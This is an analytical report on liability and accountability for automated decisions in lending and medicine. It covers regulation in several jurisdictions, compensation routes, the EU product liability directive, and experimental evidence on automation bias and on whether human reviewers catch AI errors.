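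If a firm breaks the rules, its regulator can penalise the manager responsible for the area where the breach occurred, but must show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. TSB had moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, and many of them then could not use their accounts. The regulator found that Abarca had not made sure the supplier was ready.

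That case did not involve AI, but the same reasoning would apply to a lending model. A manager could be responsible for thousands of refusals without having seen any of them. At larger banks that use their own models to calculate capital, the regulator also expects a named senior manager to take charge of managing model risk. Firms must certify each year that the staff who approve or monitor trading algorithms are fit for the job.

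The regime meets the Utah Medical Licensing Board's demand that a particular person be responsible for a decision fairly well, and it does so without requiring a review of each case. But the "reasonable steps" standard applies to managers' conduct, so a manager who arranged proper testing and monitoring could meet it even if the model went on to harm many customers. Fining a manager also doesn't compensate anyone.

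It is also unclear how much a manager must understand about a model that its developers cannot fully explain. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority to publish guidance by the end of the year on how far senior managers must be able to vouch for AI.

### Singapore, Hong Kong and Thailand

The Monetary Authority of Singapore has had voluntary principles for AI in finance since 2018. Under them, firms are responsible for the models they buy as well as those they build, and customers should be able to ask about an automated decision, appeal it and request a review. In November 2025 the authority proposed fuller guidelines for all financial institutions, covering generative AI and agents. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI and assess each use by its possible impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. Human oversight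 would depend on that assessment.

Guidelines from the Monetary Authority of Singapore are not legally binding, but the authority may consider a firm's failure to follow them when it assesses how risky the firm is. This gives them more weight than the American guidance on models, which banks can ignore without facing criticism.

In November 2024, Hong Kong's securities regulator set one of the clearest requirements for case-by-case review in finance. It classed the use of generative language models for investment recommendations, advice or research as high-risk, and it requires firms that use them this way to have a person check the output for factual accuracy before it reaches the user. The check is required because the models tend to invent facts. A qualified reader may be able to spot these errors, but would have much less to check in a credit score.

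Thailand comes closer to requiring human involvement in lending. According to *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026), the Bank of Thailand's 2025 policy requires human participation or oversight whenever a firm uses AI for a "strategic function". These include approving credit, opening accounts, and approving deposits, withdrawals and transfers.

If the policy required an employee to take part in every decision, banks could not offer instant transfers, because customers make millions of them. Oversight must therefore be enough for at least some of these functions, and the "or" in Kang's wording would let a lender choose it for credit as well. A Thai bank could then let software refuse loans while an employee monitors the results, much as a European bank could under the AI Act. The policy would rule out a lending system that nobody supervises, but few banks would want to run one.

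## Liability when no person reviewed the decision

A regulator can fine a bank or discipline a doctor, but that doesn't compensate the customer or patient, who normally has to claim money from someone. Courts developed most of the law on such claims for cases in which a person made the decision, and removing that person weakens some claims and strengthens others.

### The routes to compensation

The details vary between countries, but an injured person may have five kinds of claim:

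- *Professional negligence.* The claimant shows that a doctor or other professional owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague, and so caused the harm. This claim weakens most without a reviewer, because no professional did anything in the case.
- *The institution's own negligence.* A hospital or bank can be careless in choosing a system, testing it or responding to warnings. This claim survives, and the decision to remove human review may itself be the alleged mistake. But the claimant needs documents and experts to show what a reasonable institution would have done.
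- *Responsibility for staff and agents.* An employer must pay for harm that its employees negligently cause at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. This is called vicarious liability. It requires a negligent person, so it weakens too.
- *Product liability.* A manufacturer pays for harm that a defect causes, often without proof of carelessness. Removing the reviewer can help this claim. American drug and device makers can often defend themselves by showing that they warned the doctor, who was supposed to advise the patient, but that defence makes little sense if no doctor was involved.
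- *Breach of statute.* Some laws let people sue a firm that breaks them. Under the GDPR, for example, a person can claim compensation for harm from a breach, and a fully automated decision without a valid exception is a breach. This claim can therefore be stronger when no employee took part.

Breach of statute matters most in lending, because a lender generally has no duty to lend and refusing a loan causes no physical injury. A person who sues individually under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act can recover actual losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages.

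### Why a firm cannot blame its chatbot

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of English lawyers and academics under a senior judge, published a statement on liability for harm from AI. According to the summary in Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the panel reasoned that nobody can be vicariously liable for what software does, because software is not a legal person and can't itself be liable.

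English hospitals have a "non-delegable" duty to treat patients safely, which they cannot pass to anyone else. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concludes that a hospital is likely to be liable if AI causes the kind of harm this duty covers, even if the hospital was not negligent in using it. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) says an NHS trust would probably not avoid liability by arguing that the tool was defective.

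Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce's view that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable when AI acts autonomously and causes harm, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. A missed drug interaction is among the most foreseeable mistakes a prescribing system could make. The taskforce's statement does not bind courts, which have decided few such cases.

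In the Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, an airline denied responsibility for what its chatbot told a customer. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about fares for travel after a grandmother's death. It replied that passengers could claim the bereavement discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. The chatbot also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

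Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot gave. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument, saying it amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and binds no other court. It was also an easy case, because the chatbot had made a false statement and Moffatt had a screenshot. A refused borrower may have no false statement to cite, only a judgment about risk that could be wrong. Still, the English taskforce also takes the view that a firm must answer for false information from its chatbot, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* (2026). Utah's consumer protection law likewise prevents firms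 from claiming as a defence that generative AI committed the violation.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985, under which lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. The new directive defines software as a product. According to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024), its preamble treats AI developers as manufacturers. A company that sells someone else's system under its own name also counts as a manufacturer. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

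The injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. They do not have to prove that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Since patients rarely know how a company's software works, the directive helps them with evidence:

1. If the claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must also protect trade secrets.
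2. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
3. Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the harm if such defects typically cause harm of that kind.
4. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court presumes the rest.

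The company can try to rebut each presumption. The fourth step will probably help claimants more in Germany than in Ireland. German judges must normally be fully convinced of a fact, so "likely" is a much easier test to meet. Irish courts already decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities, so the change there may be small.

The second step could also make the AI Act's oversight rules relevant to compensation. If a medical system lacked the controls that Article 14 requires, a patient might argue after August 2028 that the court should presume a defect. The court would have to decide whether the missing control was meant to prevent the patient's injury.

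The company can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person. Its liability also isn't reduced if someone else, such as a clinic that failed to monitor the system, was partly at fault. It can't avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale if the defect came from its own updates or its failure to provide a necessary safety update. However, it can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, unless national law removes this defence.

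The directive's most important limit is that it covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of non-professional data. It does not compensate people who lose only money, so it would not help most people whom a bank's software wrongly refused. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive with JPMorgan Chase's warning in October that customers who give an AI agent their login details will bear any resulting losses.

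Products on the market before 9 December stay under the old rules. This may include Vara's Autonomous Triage, which received its certificate in September. Some countries will also be late to adopt the new rules. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not yet sent parliament a bill. A patient generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

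A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who claim that a hospital or bank used AI carelessly. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had led to the AI's output. The Commission dropped the proposal from its work programme on 11 February 2025, as Bauer notes.

Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament again called for AI liability rules in October 2026, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). A leading centre-right member replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. That reply is weak on compensation, because the AI Act gives injured people no right to damages.

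Britain has kept its own version of the 1985 rules. Mondaq reports doubts about whether they cover AI software that is not part of a physical product, and the Law Commission plans to review the rules.

### One missed interaction under three arrangements

Suppose a patient who has just run out of simvastatin, a cholesterol drug on Doctronic's list, asks to renew it. Two days earlier, another clinic prescribed the patient clarithromycin, an antibiotic. Doctors are supposed to stop simvastatin during a course of clarithromycin because the combination can break down muscle and damage the kidneys. The dispensing record shows the antibiotic, but the renewal goes through, and the patient ends up on dialysis.

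| Who decided | Whom the patient would sue | What the patient must prove | Who would probably pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) A doctor in Utah approved the renewal | The doctor and the doctor's employer | A competent doctor would have refused, which would have prevented the injury | The doctor's or employer's malpractice insurer |
| (b) An AI acted alone under Utah's waiver | Doctronic, and perhaps the doctor named on the prescription | Doctronic was careless or its software was defective, and this caused the injury | Doctronic and its insurer |
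| (c) A certified system acted alone in the EU | The manufacturer, and perhaps the clinic | The software was defective and caused the injury | The manufacturer or its insurer |

In each case the patient could also sue the pharmacy, since pharmacists are supposed to check for interactions.

If a doctor approved the renewal, the law is familiar. An expert would testify that the interaction is well known and that the doctor should have seen the antibiotic in the record. It would not be enough for the doctor to say that the software recommended the renewal, but the doctor would have a better defence if the chatbot's notes had left out the antibiotic. The doctor's insurer might then try to recover some of the money from Doctronic.

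The claim against an AI under Utah's waiver is the least certain and, as far as the public record shows, still hypothetical. Michelle Mello of Stanford said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not decided whether the company has the same responsibility as a doctor, mostly because no one has brought them the question.

The outcome could depend on which standard the court applies. If the court compares the software's decision with a competent doctor's, missing this interaction is probably enough for the patient to win. If it asks whether Doctronic took reasonable care in building and testing the software, Doctronic could win if its test results were good, even though the mistake was elementary. A product liability claim would put less weight on the company's conduct, but American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product.

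The patient would have some advantages. Doctronic has promised in its proposal to log every decision point, so the log should show whether the software had information about the antibiotic. Makers of devices with the FDA's most demanding form of approval are largely immune from such claims under state law, but a company without that approval doesn't have this immunity. The patient could still sue the doctor named on the prescription. Utah has promised not to discipline that doctor, but it has also called the doctor accountable for every order.

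Utah has little to lose financially. In its agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic promises to cover any claims against the office and the licensing division that arise from the company's work under the waiver. Patients keep their legal remedies, but the agreement does not expressly cancel disclaimers in Doctronic's terms of service.

The European patient probably has the strongest claim, if the system reached the market after the new rules took effect. The system is meant to check for interactions and had the relevant record, so a court could treat the mistake as an obvious malfunction and presume a defect. The manufacturer's certificate would not be a defence by itself. EU law also requires medical device makers to have financial cover proportionate to the risk. Suing the clinic could be harder, because national negligence law would usually apply.

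This patient may even be better off than the one whose doctor approved the renewal, because the latter has to prove that the doctor was careless. So compensation doesn't depend on a human reviewer, as long as the law makes someone else liable and that party can pay.

### Insurance and contracts

Doctronic has a malpractice policy that covers its AI and holds the AI to the same legal standard as a doctor, according to Fortune (2026). Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told IT Brief UK that "we will take the risk", whether or not the AI caused the problem. Saag, a practising doctor, takes this to mean that the company assumes the liability a doctor would usually carry (*AI Prescribing Has Entered the Chat*).

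These statements are hard to reconcile with terms of service that disclaimed liability. Utah proposed changing those terms in May. A malpractice policy pays when a company is liable, up to a limit and subject to exclusions, but it doesn't make the company liable. Utah's agreement requires Doctronic to have adequate financial resources but does not specifically require insurance.

The maker of IDx-DR, the eye-screening system, accepted liability for its diagnoses years earlier and took out malpractice insurance. The American Medical Association has held since 2019 that developers of autonomous AI should do this. Developers also have a good commercial reason to do so, since few clinics would buy a device whose diagnoses they couldn't check if they had to pay for its mistakes. But such a promise would normally cover only correct use, so a clinic that took poor photographs or ignored a referral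 could still be liable.

Some insurers are moving away from covering AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general business liability policies. These exclusions are optional, and general policies often leave out medical malpractice anyway, so they do not show that cover like Doctronic's is disappearing. Insurers still have reason to worry, because a software fault can harm thousands of patients before anyone notices and lead to many claims at once, whereas a careless doctor harms one patient at a time. Without insurance, a company can credibly promise to pay only what its own capital allows, as Bauer's model assumes.

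Contracts between developers and deployers determine who bears the final cost. The law firm Mills & Reeve explains that a hospital that has compensated a patient may be able to recover money from the developer at fault, but Clyde & Co stresses the need for a strong indemnity, a promise to cover the other side's losses. NHS Midlands and Lancashire CSU's *AI in UK Healthcare* reports that NHS purchasing contracts usually cover performance and data protection but are less consistent about liability for harm. If the contract is unclear, the trust and its clinicians carry the risk.

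The law firm A&O Shearman calls companies that build products on someone else's AI model the "squeezed middle", because they may be unable to pass liability up to the model's developer. They can try to disclaim liability to their own customers, but a hospital with any bargaining power should refuse those terms.

### Whether a reviewer secures accountability

The Utah Medical Licensing Board's position depends partly on the idea that a human reviewer gives the patient someone who must answer for the decision. But the person nearest to an automated system can end up taking the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and the company behind it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

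A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 partly fits this description. An Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was watching a video and clearly shared the fault. But federal investigators also found that Uber's software was not designed to expect pedestrians outside crossings, and that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving and had supervised its drivers poorly. Uber settled with the family, and prosecutors decided not to charge the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

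The company paid, and the driver got a criminal record. The consequences could fall similarly in medicine, because an employer or insurer usually pays for a doctor's mistake. In the United States, a malpractice payment on behalf of a named doctor goes into a national database that hospitals check before hiring, but a payment solely on behalf of a company does not. A doctor who had a few seconds to approve a renewal could therefore have the mistake on record for years, while the software's maker would have no such record.

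In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked 136 American prescribers to imagine that an AI's prescription had seriously harmed a patient, and to rate each party's responsibility from 0 to 5. On average, the prescribers held the organisations (the developer, the regulator and the health system) more responsible than the individuals (the clinician and the patient), whether or not a clinician had reviewed the case.

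The gap was smallest when the AI had reported low confidence and sent the case to a clinician, who agreed with the AI. That seems fair, since the clinician had a warning and a real choice. Respondents blamed the clinician slightly less when the AI had been confident.

This is limited evidence about what would happen in court. Prescribers have an interest in blaming organisations, and most of these prescribers worked for one hospital system. The comparison also averages the clinician with the patient, whom respondents blamed least, so it understates how much they blamed the clinician. LaRocco and colleagues did not test what happens when the reviewer has too little time, which is when Elish's concern is most serious.

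A reviewer can still make a claim easier. A patient's lawyer can question a doctor about what they read and why they agreed, and a jury will understand the answers more easily than an argument about software testing. But this helps only if the doctor considered the case. If the doctor just clicked "approve", the trial may focus too much on the click and too little on the company that designed the queue. A patient who finds it too hard to prove a software defect may also sue the doctor or hospital because that is simpler, as *Explainability matters* (2025) warns. Doctors can't protect themselves by ignoring AI either, since the English taskforce says professionals could be liable for not using it where a competent colleague would have.

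Under the EU directive, a manufacturer owes the patient full compensation even if a careless doctor contributed to the harm, so it has one less reason to use a human reviewer to limit its own liability. National law may still let the manufacturer recover part of the money from the doctor's employer.

Removing the doctor can also shift blame to the pharmacist, who is the last person to handle the prescription in arrangement (b). Doctronic's lawyers could point to the AI label on the renewal and argue that the pharmacist had a warning and a chance to stop the mistake.

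## Whether human reviewers catch AI errors

Doctors and pharmacists may fail to stop a mistake even when they have the chance. The Utah Medical Licensing Board assumes that qualified reviewers catch many errors, while Green concluded in 2021 that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms. Researchers have since run many more experiments, mostly on doctors, and the results don't fully support either view.

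### Automation bias in experiments

Automation bias first attracted attention in aviation. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithms in hiring, quotes a standard definition that covers two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, someone misses a problem because the system failed to detect it, as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour on a scan that software marked normal. In a commission error, someone follows the system's wrong advice, as when a doctor signs a prescription renewal for the wrong dose.

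*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced rated fewer than half correctly when the suggestion was wrong (45.5%, compared with 82.3% when it was right).

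Explanations don't reliably help reviewers catch AI errors. RSNA, the North American radiology society, reported on a 2024 experiment in which the AI gave physicians one of two types of explanation for its advice. With "local" explanations, which point to part of the image, physicians were right 92.8% of the time when the advice was correct and 23.6% when it was wrong. They also trusted the AI's diagnosis more quickly with these explanations, whether or not it was correct.

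But in experiments like Dratsch's, the researchers chose the errors and made them common. A real product that was wrong 30% of the time would soon lose its users' trust. Researchers in Beijing used an AI system's own mistakes instead. They gave 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals 200 MRI scans of knees and asked whether a ligament that often tears in sport had ruptured. Each clinician read every scan twice, two weeks apart, once with the AI's diagnosis and once without, in an order assigned at random.

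With the AI, the clinicians' accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%, but they still made 290 mistakes in 8,000 readings. In 132 of these (45.5%), the clinician had diagnosed the scan correctly without the AI, then agreed with the AI's wrong diagnosis. The researchers attributed these 132 mistakes to automation bias.

The 45.5% is a share of the errors that remained after the AI had corrected 833 others, not the share of the AI's mistakes that clinicians accepted. The AI was wrong in about 9% of readings, and the clinicians still reached the right diagnosis in two-thirds of those. Some of the 132 errors may also be ordinary inconsistency, since people don't always read the same scan the same way twice. Conversely, in roughly 60 readings the clinician was wrong alone but right with the AI, even though the AI was wrong.

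The researchers had warned the clinicians not to trust the AI when its confidence was low, and had shown them examples of its errors. The clinicians still did worse with the AI than without it on the scans where its confidence was lowest. The researchers later interviewed 20 of the clinicians, and all 20 denied that the AI had misled them.

That is discouraging for the AI Act, which asks providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, add that the Act gives this duty to the provider, although the bias arises in the deployer's workplace. A regulator would also struggle to prove automation bias, because for many decisions nobody knows what the unbiased answer would have been.

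### Checking a language model's answers

Language models can cite their sources, which ought to make their mistakes easier to find. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 questions alone. After answering each one, they saw CORA's answer and the sources it cited. CORA is a system built on the open-weight model Llama-4 Scout. The physicians judged whether the sources supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

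Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA. The worrying cases are those in which the physician had been right and CORA was wrong. In these cases, physicians kept their own answer 23 out of 25 times when none of the sources seemed to support CORA, but only 8 out of 23 times when at least one did. The numbers are small, but the difference is very large. The experiment made physicians assess every source, so they did check CORA's answers, but the check misled them.

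Reviewers may find it harder still to notice what an answer leaves out, because checking whether each recommendation is sensible does not reveal a missing one. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested AI systems on cases from 100 real written consultations between doctors and specialists. Depending on the system, following its advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test.

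Other trials are more encouraging. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists examined lung samples with and without AI. They adopted a wrong AI answer that made their diagnosis worse in only 12 observations, or 0.2% of the total. The equivalent figure is 1.7% in the knee study and 2.3% among the dermatologists, who abandoned a correct answer after seeing a wrong one from CORA in 17 of 736 cases. The pathologists' low share could mean that they resisted bad advice or that the AI seldom gave any.

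In a trial described in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant invented details in 6.5% of the responses from AMIE, a medical language model. Overseeing cardiologists identified most of these, and assessments by a cardiologist with AMIE contained fewer errors overall. Many of the invented details were mild, such as assuming the patient's sex. The 6.5% figure comes from the cardiologists' reports, so it excludes any they missed.

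### Whether a person and an AI do better than the AI alone

Most of these results compare people who have AI with people who don't, but a hospital that wants to remove its reviewers needs to compare the AI with a reviewer to the AI alone. Gaube and colleagues treat catching errors as a less demanding goal than "synergy", in which the reviewer and the AI together outperform either one alone.

In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled more than a hundred studies and found that people and AI working together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Wilson and colleagues point out that the combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better. If that pattern holds, human review will become less useful as AI improves.

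The best-known medical example is a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases, some with access to GPT-4 and some without. Those with access scored 76% and those without scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

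That model is now very old, but later trials had similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors improved whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after forming their own, but still did not clearly outperform the AI alone. Wu and colleagues gave 101 American doctors access to GPT-5.4. The doctors improved modestly but still scored below many AI systems working alone. Some never used the model. Those who did exchanged an average of 1.8 messages with it and often left its good suggestions out of their plans.

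Doctors also had something to add. Wu and colleagues calculate that if the doctors had included the valuable suggestions they left out, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the doctors' plans or the AI's.

Two features of these trials limit what they show about removing a reviewer. First, the doctors wrote their own plans and could ignore the AI, whereas a reviewer who approves a finished decision has to act to change it. Such a reviewer would probably keep more of the AI's suggestions, both good and bad. Second, the trials used written cases, which gave the doctor and the AI the same information. In a clinic, a doctor can examine the patient and may notice something nobody wrote down.

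### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast screening provides stronger evidence, because researchers can follow women for years and learn which cancers the screening missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and highlighted suspicious areas.

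Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so AI did not lead to more false alarms. An earlier analysis found that AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports that screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, a difference of 76. Over the next two years, doctors diagnosed 82 cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group that screening had missed, a difference of 11, which could be chance. Some of the extra cancers found in the AI group therefore probably would not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may still help, but the trial has not yet shown how much.

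The trial supports replacing the second radiologist for low-risk mammograms, but it didn't test replacing both. Jessie Gommers, the study's first author, said that it "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI", because at least one radiologist still read every mammogram.

An earlier trial, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer to that test. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, and AI alone found 2% fewer. Both results counted as no worse than standard practice. On these figures, the remaining radiologist improves detection modestly.

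### When review reduces errors

A simple formula shows why review can help in one setting and do harm in another. Suppose an AI system gets a share *e* of its decisions wrong. Reviewers catch and correct a share *c* of those errors, but they also wrongly overturn a share *f* of the correct decisions. The error rate after review is:

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first term is the errors that reviewers miss, and the second is the errors they introduce. If an AI makes 10,000 decisions with *e* = 2%, 200 are wrong, and reviewers who catch half of them leave 100 errors. If the reviewers also overturn 0.2% of the 9,800 correct decisions, they add about 20 errors, and the final error rate is 1.2%. If they overturn 1.5%, they add 147, and the rate is about 2.5%, which is higher than the 2% without review.

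Review reduces errors only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. In this example, *f* has to stay below about 1%. If the AI improves until 0.5% of its decisions are wrong, *f* has to stay below 0.25%. A reviewer whose *c* and *f* stay the same could therefore start adding more errors than they remove as the AI improves.

The formula also implies that rubber-stamping does less harm than one might expect. A reviewer who approves everything has a *c* and an *f* of zero, so the error rate stays the same. That reviewer costs money and may give false reassurance, but a confident reviewer who often disagrees for bad reasons adds new errors.

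The published counts from two of the experiments are detailed enough to fill in the formula:

| Experiment | AI wrong (*e*) | AI errors avoided (*c*) | Correct AI answers lost (*f*) | Wrong after human decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 9.1% | 67% | 0.7% | 3.6% |
| Dermatology questions | 12.5% | 34% | 10.4% | 17.4% |

The knee clinicians removed more than half of the AI's errors, even though the AI was more accurate than they were on their own. This is an exception to the pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found. The dermatologists did worse than CORA would have done alone, mainly because they often stuck to their own wrong answers when CORA was right.

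The design of the experiments may explain part of the difference. The dermatologists had to commit to an answer before they saw CORA's, while the knee clinicians saw the AI's diagnosis together with the original scan, so they could check the diagnosis directly. If the knee clinicians' *c* and *f* stayed the same as the AI improved, their review would stop reducing errors once the AI's error rate fell to about 1%.

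Review also has to be worth the time it takes. In the favourable version of the example, it prevents about 80 errors in 10,000 decisions. At five minutes per decision, reviewers would spend 833 hours, or about ten hours for each error prevented. Ten hours is little time to spend preventing an error that could put a patient on dialysis, but a lot to spend preventing a small extra charge on a small loan.

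### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts every error equally. Suppose an AI error, such as renewing a dangerous drug, does ten times as much harm as an error a reviewer introduces, such as delaying a safe drug. Without review, the 200 errors in the example do 2,000 units of harm. With the worse reviewers, the 100 missed errors and 147 new ones do 1,147 units, so review reduces harm even though it increases the number of errors.

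Instead of approving or overturning the AI's decision, a reviewer can ask the patient a question or order a blood test, which may resolve the doubt but adds some delay. When a decision has many possible answers, a reviewer can correctly reject the AI's answer and then choose another wrong one.

Review may also change how other people behave. An applicant might lie less if a person could read the file, and a company might test its software more carefully if doctors will see every mistake. But developers can also become less careful if they expect the reviewer to catch whatever they miss. Reviewers' corrections can reveal a fault that affects thousands of later cases, and a count of today's errors would not include those cases.

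The hardest problem is measuring *c* and *f*. Utah's agreement rates don't provide them, because a disagreement between a doctor and the software doesn't establish which was right. Lenders have even more trouble, because they learn whether approved borrowers repay but not whether the people they refused would have, so they can't tell when an underwriter has upheld a wrongful refusal. In fraud work, banks can usually find out sooner whether a decision was right, since they can ask the customer about a blocked payment. The medical results are a poor guide to *c* and *f* in lending or fraud work, because an underwriter looking at a credit score has nothing as informative as a scan to check it against.

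### Loss of skill

Reviewers may also catch fewer errors as they get used to AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to spot growths in the bowel. The centres then used AI for examinations on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

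The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of 648. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

The study did not randomly assign anyone to the earlier or later period, and something other than AI may have changed between them. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The study also can't distinguish lost skill from reduced effort on days without AI. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas as before, so the growths they missed may mostly have been less dangerous.

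A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 13 doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. For experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before the AI and 27.2% after its removal, a difference that could easily be chance. Inexperienced doctors improved while they had the AI and lost most of that gain afterwards, but they did not fall below their starting rate.

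The two results may be compatible, because the Norwegian measure excludes small polyps while the Polish one counts adenomas of any size. Some of the inexperienced Norwegian endoscopists also performed fewer than 30 examinations after the AI was removed. Loss of skill is a plausible risk, but nobody has firmly established it.

Neither study tests the situation full automation would create, because these doctors kept performing colonoscopies throughout. A radiologist who no longer reads normal mammograms, or a doctor who no longer renews routine prescriptions, would lose much more practice and would then judge only the cases that were difficult for the software.

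### Conditions for effective review

*Beyond Automation*, a paper on medical responsibility, argues that clinicians cannot meaningfully supervise an AI system if they lack the knowledge, authority, time, information or independence to challenge it.

Cigna's reviewers spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial, which is clearly too little time. Reviewers also speed up on their own when an AI offers an answer. In the knee study, clinicians who didn't specialise in sports injuries took 16.1 seconds per scan without the AI and 8.9 with it, while the specialists hardly changed pace. The non-specialists were also misled most often, though inexperience probably explains much of that.

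People defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education. This is a reason to doubt any review based only on a chatbot's notes, with no independent information. Reviewers can preserve their independence by recording their own answer before they see the AI's, but this takes as long as doing the job without AI, and the dermatologists' results show that people may then stick to their first answer.

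Another option is to hide the AI's answer when it is likely to mislead. The Beijing researchers estimated that hiding it for 16 of the 200 knee scans would have cut the misleading cases from 132 to 77, while helpful corrections would have fallen only from 833 to 806. They chose the 16 scans using results from the same experiment, so the benefit would probably be smaller on new scans. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, a simulation study, found that hiding doubtful answers helps when the human is more accurate than the AI, but showing every answer works better when the AI is more accurate.

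Gaube and colleagues argue that an overseer needs both the understanding to recognise a problem and enough control to act on it. Formal power to overrule the software is of little use to an employee whose manager penalises disagreement, as naviHealth's alleged targets would have done. Lenders can create the same pressure without any target. If an underwriter overturns a refusal and the borrower defaults, the underwriter is on record as having approved the loan, but nobody is likely to blame them for upholding a wrong refusal.

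Reviewers need to see real errors often enough to keep looking for them. A reviewer who checks 50 decisions a day will see an error about once a day if the AI is wrong 2% of the time, but only about once a month if it is wrong 0.1% of the time. Between errors, the reviewer learns from every case that agreeing is correct. Dratsch and colleagues used only ten correct suggestions to establish trust before introducing errors.

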